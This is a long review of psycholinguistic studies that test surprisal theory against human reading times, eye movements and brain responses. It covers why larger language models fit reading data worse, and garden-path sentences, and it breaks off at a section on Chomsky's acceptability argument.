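Studies of natural text don't randomly assign words to high-surprisal and low-surprisal conditions, so researchers can control only for the confounds they think of and can measure well. Brothers and Kuperberg were especially concerned about word frequency. In natural text, probabilities from three-word models correlate at about 0.8 with frequency, and frequency has a logarithmic effect on reading time. If the regression's frequency measure is imperfect, the regression could attribute part of that effect to surprisal, and the curve relating probability to reading time would look logarithmic whatever the effect of context.

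The overlap with frequency is partly built into the definition of surprisal:

−log P(word | context) = −log P(word) − PMI(word, context)

The first term on the right depends only on the word's overall frequency, and the PMI measures how much the context raises its probability. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction* that once a regression includes log frequency, PMI predicts reading times exactly as well as surprisal. A regression with 3 ms per bit of surprisal and 2 ms per bit of −log P(word) makes the same predictions as one with 5 ms per bit of −log P(word) and −3 ms per bit of PMI. We therefore can't determine from the fit whether the effect of frequency is 2 ms or 5 ms per bit.

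Opedal and colleagues then removed from surprisal the part that a linear function of log frequency could predict. The remainder explained much less of the variation in reading times than ordinary surprisal did, so they concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the role of context. A strong raw correlation between surprisal and reading time is therefore weak evidence of how much context matters. The result doesn't cancel the gains that Wilcox and colleagues measured, because their baseline already included frequency.

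Another way to isolate the effect of context is to limit how much of it the model sees. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) did this with eye-tracking data from Chilean readers of Spanish, controlling for frequency and word length. The standardised effect of surprisal on total duration was 0.073 when mGPT saw the previous 20 words, 0.062 with ten, 0.057 with five and 0.050 with three. More context strengthened the effect, but three words were enough to produce about two-thirds of the 20-word effect. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found that these statistics affect reading even after accounting for surprisal based on the full context. That conflicts with Levy's claim that everything in a reader's mind affects effort through a single probability for each word.

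Reading times may also reflect what readers expect before they reach a word. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested this with contextual entropy, the average surprisal of all the words that could come next. If eight words are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits whichever one appears. They found substantial evidence that entropy affects reading times beyond the effect of surprisal. Wilcox and colleagues found a similar but weaker result. Adding entropy to surprisal improved mGPT's predictions of first-pass duration in eight of the eleven languages, significantly in five, while replacing surprisal with entropy usually made predictions worse. Readers seem to allocate some reading time to a word before they reach it, which is not part of the original theory.

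Readers normally get a blurred view of the next word before they look at it directly. When experimenters replace that preview with a different word or random letters, the effect of predictability on first fixations and first-pass duration disappears, though it remains in go-past duration. Some researchers conclude that the early effect comes from recognising the word's form rather than from working out what the sentence means. Shain and colleagues reply that false previews may delay interpretation, or that readers may learn to rely less on prediction when previews are false. They can't tell which explanation is right from their own data, because all their eye-tracking corpora used normal previews.

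## Why better language models fit reading times worse

In Shain and colleagues' comparison, the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, although GPT-3 is much better at predicting text. If readers' expectations matched the statistics of the language around them, the more accurate model should have predicted reading times better, as it did in early studies. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell compared n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, with LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. They reported that the fit to reading times improved linearly as perplexity fell. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) added transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most current language models, and models with lower perplexity again fit the Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories data better.

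### The reversal

The first clear exception came from Japanese. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 models in English and 111 in Japanese, varying the architecture, the amount of text and the length of training. In English, the rank correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87, so models with lower perplexity tended to fit reading times better. In Japanese, this held only for models with a perplexity above 400. Below 400, the correlation was +0.53, so models with lower perplexity tended to fit worse, and the best-fitting model was an LSTM trained for only 1,000 updates on a tenth of the text. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspected that the language explained the difference, because reading times vary more within a Japanese sentence than within an English one, and further training evened out the models' surprisal. But they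 had only about 6,000 data points in Japanese, compared with 215,000 in English.

The same reversal then appeared in English with larger models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, the smallest model fit best and each larger model fit worse, for both the Natural Stories self-paced reading times and the Dundee go-past durations. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset, and narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 on Natural Stories.

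These models still generally fit reading times better than the ones trained for the 2020 study, so fit seemed to rise at first and then fall as models improved. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the turning point in eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They could do this with Pythia because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved throughout training.

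Most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. At that point, model size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, each larger model fit worse than the next smaller one. Oh and Schuler also trained eight models no larger than the smallest Pythia. The smallest of these reached their best fit later and then levelled off, apparently because they lacked the capacity to predict words too accurately.

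When Oh and Schuler plotted fit against perplexity, models of all sizes lay on a single curve that rose and then fell. The early studies had mostly covered the rising part. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because the regressions left out word frequency, and including it might move the peak.

### Did the models see the test texts?

If large models had memorised the texts in the reading-time corpora during training, their surprisal on those texts would be too low for reasons unrelated to how people read. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) searched Pythia's training text and an open copy of GPT-2's for five English reading corpora. For each passage, it found the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the training text. Only some of the short Provo passages appeared in full, mostly fewer than ten times among billions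 of tokens.

They then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 21 billion tokens that never shared more than 11 tokens in a row with any of the passages. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five corpora. When Oh and colleagues trained the models on the reading texts themselves, fit fell most for the larger ones. Leakage would therefore exaggerate the reversal, but it isn't the cause. The search could not detect paraphrases, though a paraphrase would help a model predict the exact next word less than a verbatim copy would.

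### Rare words

In their 2022 study, Oh and Schuler also examined which words made the larger models fit reading times worse. The larger models gave especially low surprisal to names, other nouns and adjectives, and the regressions predicted that people would read these words faster than they did. For example, a model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis", but people tend to take longer to read names than common nouns. For these groups of words, surprisal from the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits.

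Errors on rare words also distort the predictions for common ones, because the regression uses one rate for all words. Suppose readers slow down by 36 ms at a name and 9 ms at "and". If a small model gives these words 12 and 3 bits, a rate of 3 ms per bit fits both. A larger model that predicts names better gives them 8 and 3 bits. Fitting the name now takes a rate of 4.5 ms per bit, which predicts 13.5 ms for "and". Any rate between 3 and 4.5 predicts too short a time for the name and too long a time for "and". Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error, with predicted times too long for function words such as conjunctions.

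Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested this explanation on four model families and four corpora. They divided each corpus's words into fifths by frequency. On every corpus, the disadvantage of better models was significantly greater in the rarest fifth than in the others.

Up to training step 1,000, Pythia models of all sizes learn to predict common words and then start on rarer ones, which improves their fit to reading times. From about step 2,000, the larger models predict rare words better than the smaller ones do, and their fit to reading times worsens. To find out why larger models predict rare words better, Oh and colleagues limited the context to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal on rare words rose for all models, but more for larger ones, so part of their advantage comes from distant context. The rest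 comes from stronger associations between nearby words.

This is good evidence about where the misfit arises, and it gives researchers who control for predictability a reason not to use the largest available model. It doesn't explain why readers fail to predict the words that larger models do.

### Superhuman memory

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that the models remember too much. Part of their argument is that large models have better long-term memory for facts than people do. Someone who reads "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" can predict "Tupelo" only if they learned the fact and still remember it, whereas the fact probably appears many times in a large model's training data. They cite work in which training a model on some biology and physics text improved its fit to expert readers, but training it on too much made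 the fit worse.

The other part of the explanation is short-term memory. A transformer retains access to every earlier word in its context window. When a passage repeats, it may give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, but people reading the repeated passage speed up less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Several studies have also improved the fit to reading times by limiting the model's input to a few recent words or by giving those words more weight.

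Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence observational and preliminary, because it comes mostly from natural texts not designed to test memory. They propose timing people as they read sentences about real facts, then asking which facts they knew. If long-term memory is the problem, a large model should best fit the reading times of people who knew the facts.

To be human-like, a model trained on only as much text as a person encounters would also have to learn more efficiently. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12. A Pythia model has processed about that many tokens after 50 training steps, when it is still learning the most common ones, and its fit to reading times peaks at about 20 times that amount, so people evidently learn more from each word. Oh and Linzen suggest changing the architecture and the training objective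 as well as the amount of text, for example by rewarding a model for predicting words close in meaning to the right one.

### Short word sequences

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests instead that reading times on natural text mostly reflect simple statistics of neighbouring words, and that models fit worse once they learn more complex patterns.

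An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram probability is a word's overall frequency, a bigram probability depends on the previous word, and a trigram probability depends on the previous two. If a corpus contains "strong" 10,000 times and "strong coffee" 200 times, the bigram probability of "coffee" after "strong" is 200 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02, which is a surprisal of 5.6 bits. When a long sequence never occurs in the corpus, the calculation uses a shorter one instead.

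The proposal is based on the timing of brain responses and eye movements. The N400, a brain response 300 to 500 ms after a person first sees a word, seems to reflect the brain activating what it knows about the word. The brain combines the word with the rest of the sentence later. But readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and they need at least 110 ms of that to prepare the next eye movement. They must therefore start preparing to leave a word within about 450 ms of first looking at the previous one, while the N400 to that previous word is still under way. This argument implies that the decision to move on often can't depend on a full understanding of the context, but it could depend on which words came just before, since the reader only has to have recognised them.

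Michaelov and Levy first counted n-grams in six text collections, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared the resulting surprisals with average reading times for 2,449 words in the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with reading times, and the correlation fell with each longer sequence, up to five words. Larger collections improved the estimates for sequences of three or more words but generally weakened their correlation with reading times. For shorter sequences, larger collections, if anything, slightly strengthened the correlation.

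They then calculated how strongly the surprisal from each checkpoint of Pythia, a neural model, correlated with reading times and with n-gram surprisal. The two correlations rose and fell together. For first-pass duration in Provo and bigram surprisal, the correlation between them was 0.993 for Pythia and 0.989 and 0.986 for two other neural model families. On GECO, it was at least 0.967 for all three families. Earlier work had found that Pythia's predictions are closest to bigram and trigram statistics at about training step 1,000, which is also where Oh and Schuler found the best fit to reading times.

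These figures come from simple correlations that don't control for word length or frequency. Unigram surprisal measures frequency, so its high correlation with reading times partly reflects the familiar finding that people read common words quickly. Many properties of a model change together during training, and any that peaked near step 1,000 would track reading times in the same way. *From Exposure to Expectation* controlled for length and frequency in its Spanish data and found that longer contexts strengthened the effect of surprisal. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the n-gram account.

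Michaelov and Levy accept that longer-range connections affect reading, and they don't claim that n-grams explain all effects of context. Their account is also compatible with the findings on rare words. A few preceding words often give little information about which rare noun comes next, so a model that relies on them still assigns that noun a suitably high surprisal.

### Mixed results in Chinese

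Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, tested both the reversal and the n-gram account in Chinese. They trained five Pythia-style models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared 40 checkpoints of each with eye-tracking data from a detective novel (GECO-CN), news reports (HKP) and encyclopedia-style texts (MECO). This is the gain in log-likelihood for first-pass duration, averaged over late checkpoints:

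| Parameters | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| HKP | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| MECO | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |

The gains depend on the amount of data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On GECO-CN, larger models fit better on all three measures: first fixation, first-pass duration and total duration. On MECO, the largest model fit worst on all three. HKP also showed a reversal, though for total duration the middle-sized model fit best and the largest (396) fit slightly better than the smallest (365).

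The n-gram account explains only part of this. On HKP and MECO, the models' fit declined as their surprisal diverged from trigram surprisal. On GECO-CN, the largest model's surprisal diverged as much as it did on HKP, but its fit fell only 1% to 3% from its peak, compared with 24% to 41% on HKP. Zhu and colleagues took their n-gram statistics from Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for the novel used in GECO-CN.

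Genre doesn't seem to explain why GECO-CN differs. It is the only fiction among the three corpora, but the English GECO corpus is also a detective novel, and the studies by Oh and his colleagues found the usual reversal there. Model scale doesn't explain the difference either, since the models trained without leaked text were smaller and had seen fewer tokens, yet still showed the reversal on GECO. For now the Chinese exception has no good explanation. English results vary too. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, compared three model families on eight English corpora and found that the gain from surprisal shrank with model size in 18 of the 24 combinations.

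### Predictions from inner layers

All these results use a model's final output, but a large model's intermediate layers may predict reading times better. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. Normally the model converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Earlier layers may encode information in a different form, so the tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer.

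Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used these methods on 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. Here are the average logit-lens gains for three of their datasets, with the layers grouped into fifths:

| Data | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, first-pass duration | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
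| Natural Stories, self-paced | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Early and middle layers fit the faster measures best, while late layers fit the slower Maze task best. The best inner layers of large models fit at least as well as those of small models. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated how human-like large models are because they looked only at the models' output.

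The comparison favors large models somewhat, because they have more layers to choose from. As Riccio and Maturo point out, Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, used a stricter test with 12 newer models and people reading English as a second language. They chose a layer using 11 texts and tested it on a twelfth. The chosen layer still generally fit slightly better than the final one.

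Researchers can also predict reading times from a layer's whole vector instead of converting the layer into a probability. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, did this in five languages, mostly with mGPT, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers. In English, vectors from early layers predicted first fixations and first-pass duration better than surprisal did, but surprisal was often as good or better for total duration. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures were often at least as good as the vectors, depending on the measure. A vector this long can capture many properties of a word besides its predictability. According to Riccio and Maturo, other researchers have found that untrained networks of the same size reproduce much of the fit of such vectors.

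Riccio and Maturo asked whether it matters how late in the network a model settles on its prediction. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal from layer to layer, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| ÷ Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is that layer's position in the network, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose two words in a four-layer model both start at 14 bits and end at 4. If the surprisal of one falls by 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits over the four layers, its depth is 0.3, and if the other falls by 1, 1, 2 and 6 bits, its depth is 0.7.

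Across eight English corpora and ten models, people took longer over words with greater depth, and over the words after them, than over equally surprising words with less depth. Adding depth improved the fit to reading times by only 0.26 thousandths of a nat per word, about 2% of the improvement from surprisal itself. This improvement disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers. It also varied between corpora, depending on OneStop for GPT-2 and on Natural Stories for Pythia. An analysis that treated the eight corpora as a sample of possible corpora found no significant average improvement. If the effect is real, reading times reflect something that the final probability leaves out, but the effect is far too small to explain why better language models fit reading times worse.

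### Instruction tuning

Most of this work uses base models. Instruction tuning isn't aimed at predicting ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect it to improve reading-time fit. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models often fit reading times worse than base models. Kuribayashi and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that studies of brain activity have found the opposite. A small base model is therefore usually better than a chat model for predicting reading times on natural text, even though the chat model is much better at answering questions about that text.

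## Controlled experiments on sentences, reading tasks and brain responses

Stories and news articles contain few sentences that are hard to parse, so they only weakly test whether surprisal theory explains that kind of difficulty. A model could fail badly on those sentences and still fit a corpus of such text well overall. In a controlled experiment, researchers write pairs of sentences that share the words of interest but differ in one source of difficulty. The difference in reading time between the two measures that difficulty in milliseconds, so surprisal has to predict its size as well as its direction.

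### A garden-path sentence, word by word

Many of these experiments use garden-path sentences. One example is "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", from Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. A reader meets it in this order:

1. "The girl" is probably the subject of the sentence.
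2. "fed" looks like the main verb, with the girl doing the feeding. It could also start a shortened relative clause, "the girl (who was) fed", but that is much rarer.
3. "the lamb" fits both analyses. It is either the animal that the girl feeds or the food that someone gives her.
4. "remained" is another verb, and the main-verb analysis has no place for it. The sentence must mean that someone fed the girl the lamb and she remained calm.
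5. "relatively calm" is easy in itself, but readers are often still slow here because of spillover.

The control sentence is "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", in which "who was" rules out reading "fed" as the main verb. Since "remained relatively calm" is the same in both sentences, differences in word length or frequency can't explain why people read it more slowly in the ambiguous one. Psycholinguists call the extra time the garden-path effect.

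### Predicting the size of the slowdown

Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) used surprisal theory to predict how large this effect should be. If each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time everywhere, a rate learned from easy sentences should also hold for hard ones. The test has four steps:

1. Time people as they read ordinary sentences, called fillers.
2. Fit a regression to the fillers, controlling for word length, frequency and position, to find how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds.
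3. Measure how much more surprisal the model gives the key words in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.
4. Convert that difference into milliseconds and compare it with the slowdown in real readers.

Van Schijndel and Linzen found that surprisal from LSTMs predicted a slowdown, but it was far smaller than the one readers showed. Surprisal also failed to predict which of three constructions was hardest, though their two datasets, from 73 and 224 people, were too small to establish the order of difficulty.

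One possible reason is that people give more weight to unexpected syntax than to unexpected words. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) estimated a separate rate for syntactic surprisal. The predicted effects grew but were still much too small.

Huang and colleagues then ran the test on a much larger scale. They had 2,000 people read 92 sentences each at their own pace: 40 fillers from the Provo corpus and 52 experimental sentences. Every participant read every construction, and each item had between 220 and 440 readers. These are the slowdowns on the word after the critical one, where most effects were largest:

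| Source of difficulty | Example | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened relative clause | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms |
| Verb without an object | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms |
| Clause without "that" | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms |
| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately | 57 ms |
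| Clause describing the more distant noun | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | 27 ms |
| Clause describing the nearer noun | Janet charmed the executives of the assistant who decides almost everything | No clear effect |
| Object relative clause | The bus driver that the kids followed | No clear effect |

Huang and colleagues used surprisal from an LSTM and the smallest GPT-2. Both models predicted the direction of most effects but greatly underestimated their size, and neither got the order of the three garden-path constructions right. The models also explained only part of the variation between sentences of the same type. That variation was mostly not noise, and it was large. In the "attacked" construction, the slowdown ranged from 59 to 258 ms.

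*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for the "fed" construction. GPT-2's surprisal for "remained" and the next two words is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous sentence than in the control. At roughly 2 ms per bit, this predicts a slowdown of 8 ms, but people took over 300 ms longer to read the three words. Predicting 300 ms at the same rate would require a difference of 150 bits, which no plausible adjustment to GPT-2's probabilities would produce, because the words would have to be about 10^45 times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control.

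Answers to the comprehension questions suggest that many readers never fully recovered. Some questions, such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", tested whether readers had reached the right analysis. Only 44% of answers to these were correct for the "fed" construction and 37% for the "attacked" construction, compared with 91% for the fillers.

Huang and colleagues also built sentences with agreement errors from the "attacked" items, using the same critical verbs. These errors slowed readers by 57 ms, compared with 150 ms for grammatical sentences that had misled them. This fits the older idea that readers stop to repair a wrong analysis, since an agreement error leaves them with no better analysis to find.

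### Do people keep fewer analyses open?

A defender of surprisal theory could reply that GPT-2's probabilities don't match human expectations. A language model may keep many analyses of a sentence open at once, while people keep only a few. If readers have already dropped the relative-clause analysis when they reach "remained", the word's surprisal should be higher for them than for GPT-2.

The probability of a word is an average over the analyses that are still open, weighted by how probable each one is:

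P(word | context) = Σ P(word | analysis, context) × P(analysis | context)

Suppose the main-verb analysis has a probability of 0.9 and gives "remained" a probability of 0.001, while the relative-clause analysis has a probability of 0.1 and gives it 0.05. The total probability of "remained" is 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0059, a surprisal of 7.4 bits. For a reader who has dropped the relative-clause analysis, the probability is only 0.001, or 10 bits. Dropping that analysis therefore increases the garden-path effect by 2.6 bits, or only about 5 ms at 2 ms per bit.

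Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words and keep up to a set number of possible analyses after each word. They trained 20 of these models and varied the limit from 1 to 1,000. The predicted garden-path effects were largest with roughly 2 to 10 analyses and shrank as the limit rose further. The effects were smallest with only one analysis, because the models' analyses were so poor that the key word was unexpected in the control sentences too.

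Even the largest predicted effects were far smaller than the human ones. Timkey and colleagues then removed every correct analysis by hand, leaving the models with only incorrect ones, and the predictions were still much too small. The models gave "remained" too much probability even under the analysis that makes it ungrammatical, so a different way of discarding analyses wouldn't help. The models also fit reading times on the filler sentences better when they kept more analyses. A fixed limit on how many analyses people keep would therefore have to be low to explain garden paths but high to explain ordinary sentences.

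### Training a model on the slowdowns

Cotterell reports that Yoshida and colleagues took another approach in 2026, training language models further on garden-path reading times until the models' surprisal reproduced the slowdowns that ordinary models underestimate. This shows that at least one language model has surprisals that match the slowdowns, so GPT-2's failure to match them doesn't rule out every version of surprisal theory.

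It doesn't show that readers share the fitted model's expectations, though, because the training used the measurements that the theory is supposed to explain. The tautology argument shows that some language model can fit almost any pattern of difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the ability to build such models may make the theory "unfalsifiable in practice". Better evidence would be a model that learned from one construction and then predicted the slowdown in others.

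The fitted models still did not capture the difference in reading difficulty between subject and object relative clauses. People generally find "the bus driver that the kids followed" harder than "the bus driver that followed the kids". Memory theories attribute this to the effort of connecting "followed" to the distant "bus driver". Surprisal theory instead predicts difficulty earlier, at "the kids", as in Hale's account of "the man who you saw". Huang and colleagues found the slowdown at the verb, as memory theories predict, but they caution that it could be spillover from "the kids".

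### Where the missing time goes

Self-paced reading combines everything a reader does at a word into one time. To separate moving forward from going back, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read the same sentences. They tested 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of many kinds, including some with built-in memory limits. The table gives average effects for the three garden-path constructions, with the closest predictions from the main models:

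| Effect of the ambiguity | Critical word, people | Critical word, model | Next word, people | Next word, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rise in how often the eyes go back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time when the eyes go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers moved on without going back, GPT-2's surprisal predicted about the right slowdown. The one clear exception was the word after the critical one in the shortened relative clauses, where readers slowed by 33 ms and GPT-2 predicted 11 ms. No model came close to predicting how often readers went back or how long they then spent rereading. Models with more parameters and more training predicted even smaller garden-path effects.

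Changing the shape of the curve relating surprisal to reading time wouldn't solve the problem either. Timkey and colleagues compared critical words in the garden-path sentences with filler words of similar surprisal. For words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, when readers' eyes went back from the following word, go-past time averaged 802 ms in the fillers and 1,840 ms in the garden paths. Any curve based only on surprisal would predict about the same time for both groups.

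They conclude that surprisal captures the effort of routine reading but leaves out the effort of noticing and repairing a wrong analysis. This interpretation is reasonable, but readers were not assigned to move forward or go back, so the forward cases may include many in which the reader had the right analysis all along or never noticed the problem. The close fit for forward reading therefore doesn't prove that surprisal covers the full effort of resolving an ambiguity without rereading. The gap in rereading is too large to be explained by the lack of assignment.

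In their study of open analyses, Timkey and colleagues suggest that a spike in surprisal could still signal that an analysis has failed, with a separate process determining how long the repair takes. This account would need a more complicated linking function than a fixed number of milliseconds per bit.

### Reading again and reading for an answer

Experimenters can also change the reader's task while keeping the text the same. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) used the OneStop eye-tracking data, collected as people read newspaper articles and answered a question after each paragraph. Half of them saw the question before the paragraph, so they knew what to look for. Everyone read ten articles, then reread two of them with new questions.

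Surprisal theory suggests that a model should predict reading times better when it has the same information as the reader. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore calculated surprisal with two kinds of context. The standard context was the earlier part of the paragraph. The matching context added the question for people who had seen it in advance, and a full copy of the paragraph for those rereading it.

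With the standard context, surprisal had a roughly linear effect on first-pass duration in every condition, but it predicted reading times less well when people were looking for an answer or rereading. The matching context did not significantly improve the predictions for people looking for an answer. For people who were rereading, it made surprisal nearly always useless as a predictor, because a model with a copy of the paragraph in its context could predict almost every word, so surprisal was close to zero throughout. Adding the participants' instructions to the prompt didn't help.

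Gruteke Klein and colleagues mainly used the smallest Pythia model, which fit the reading times best of 30 models. The others, including one with 70 billion parameters, gave similar results. Transformers contain components called induction heads, which detect that a sequence is repeating and raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. This is the unusually strong short-term memory that Oh and Linzen describe. The readers saw other paragraphs between the two readings, while the model usually got the second copy immediately after the first. A check that included the intervening paragraphs gave similar results.

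The rereading result is better evidence of a problem with the models' memory than with surprisal theory, because the theory concerns the reader's own expectations. The result for people looking for an answer is harder to interpret. The models may have failed to use the question as a person would, or reading times may depend on goals as well as difficulty. Someone looking for a date can skim a paragraph that contains no dates, however difficult it is. If reading times do depend on goals, improving the models' probabilities wouldn't be enough to predict them.

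### Surprisal for a particular reader

Matching the model to what a reader knows has predicted reading times better. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*, used eye-tracking data from 43 biology students and 32 physics students in Germany, who all read six short textbook passages from each subject. Students read their own subject faster, especially the technical terms.

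Škrjanec and Demberg trained one copy of a small German GPT-2 further on biology articles and another on physics articles. They then compared three kinds of surprisal. General surprisal came from the original model. Text-matched surprisal came from the model trained on the passage's subject. Reader-matched surprisal came from the model trained on the subject the reader studied, biology or physics, whatever the passage was about. For example, when a physics student read about DNA repair, the reader-matched values came from the physics model.

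These are the gains in log-likelihood over a baseline that already included each student's expertise and whether a word was a technical term:

| Reading measure | General | Text-matched | Reader-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass duration | 77.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Go-past duration | 110.6 | 114.5 | 154.6 |
| Total duration | 141.3 | 145.4 | 175.8 |

Reader-matched surprisal predicted go-past and total duration significantly better than text-matched surprisal did, but not first-pass duration. The text-matched models predicted the passages more accurately, so this is another case in which predicting text better doesn't mean predicting reading times better. Training also helped only up to a point, as in the similar work that Oh and Linzen cite.

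The experiment comes close to what Cotterell asks for, because a student's subject is known independently of the reading times. The experiment isn't fully independent of the reading times, however, because Škrjanec and Demberg chose how much extra training to use by looking at the fit to those times. They also left the regression terms for individual readers and words out of their significance tests, which may therefore overstate how certain the differences are. A model of each subject is a crude substitute for what a particular student has read.

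### The N400 and what it leaves out

Reading times show that a word caused a delay, but not what the brain was doing during it. Researchers study this with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The N400, the brain response in Michaelov and Levy's argument about timing, is a negative shift in voltage that is larger when a word is less expected. In "She stirred some sugar into her shoe", "shoe" should produce a much larger N400 than "tea" would. Researchers average over many sentences because the response to a single word is hard to separate from other brain activity.

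An odd word like "shoe" is improbable, implausible and unrelated in meaning to the rest of the sentence, so any of these properties could explain the N400. In 2024, Michaelov and colleagues separated these properties by using sentences whose last words differed in predictability, plausibility and similarity to the most likely ending. GPT-3's surprisal accounted for the size of the N400 better than people's cloze responses, their plausibility ratings or measures of similarity in meaning. This suggests that several apparently different N400 effects may all reflect predictability. Surprisal predicts the N400 better than it predicts garden-path reading times, though a test on sentence endings provides little evidence about complicated syntax.

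A general model gives a word the same surprisal for every reader, so it can't reproduce a difference between two people reading the same sentence. Škrjanec and Demberg cite experiments by Troyer and colleagues in which information that conflicted with a reader's own knowledge of a subject produced a larger N400.

The N400 is only part of the brain's response. Timkey and colleagues describe an experiment that recorded eye movements and EEG together while people read sentences with anomalous endings. The endings produced an N400 whether or not readers looked back at earlier text. When readers did look back, the endings also produced a large P600, a later positive shift that researchers have linked to detecting errors or to difficulty fitting a word into the sentence. This resembles the eye-tracking results for garden paths, where surprisal predicted forward reading but not rereading. The parallel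 is indirect because the garden-path study did not record EEG.

Brain responses to natural language also suggest that surprisal misses some of the work of building sentence structure. Timkey and colleagues cite studies in which measures of that work explained variation that surprisal did not, both in EEG and in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Cotterell reports a 2025 finding by Lin and Schuler that surprisal from larger models fits fMRI data less well, just as it does reading times.

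## Acceptability judgements and sentence probability

Reading times and brain responses show how people process a sentence as it unfolds. Linguists who study grammar more often ask people whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Since people mostly write grammatical sentences, a model trained on their text should give ungrammatical ones high surprisal. It often does, but many grammatical sentences have high surprisal too.

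### Chomsky's two sentences

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers accept the first as grammatical. They also remember it more easily and say it with normal intonation rather than like a list. Chomsky assumed that no part of either sentence had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat the two as equally remote from English, and so could not explain why only one is grammatical. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) traces the generative school of linguistics, which describes grammar with formal rules, back to this argument.

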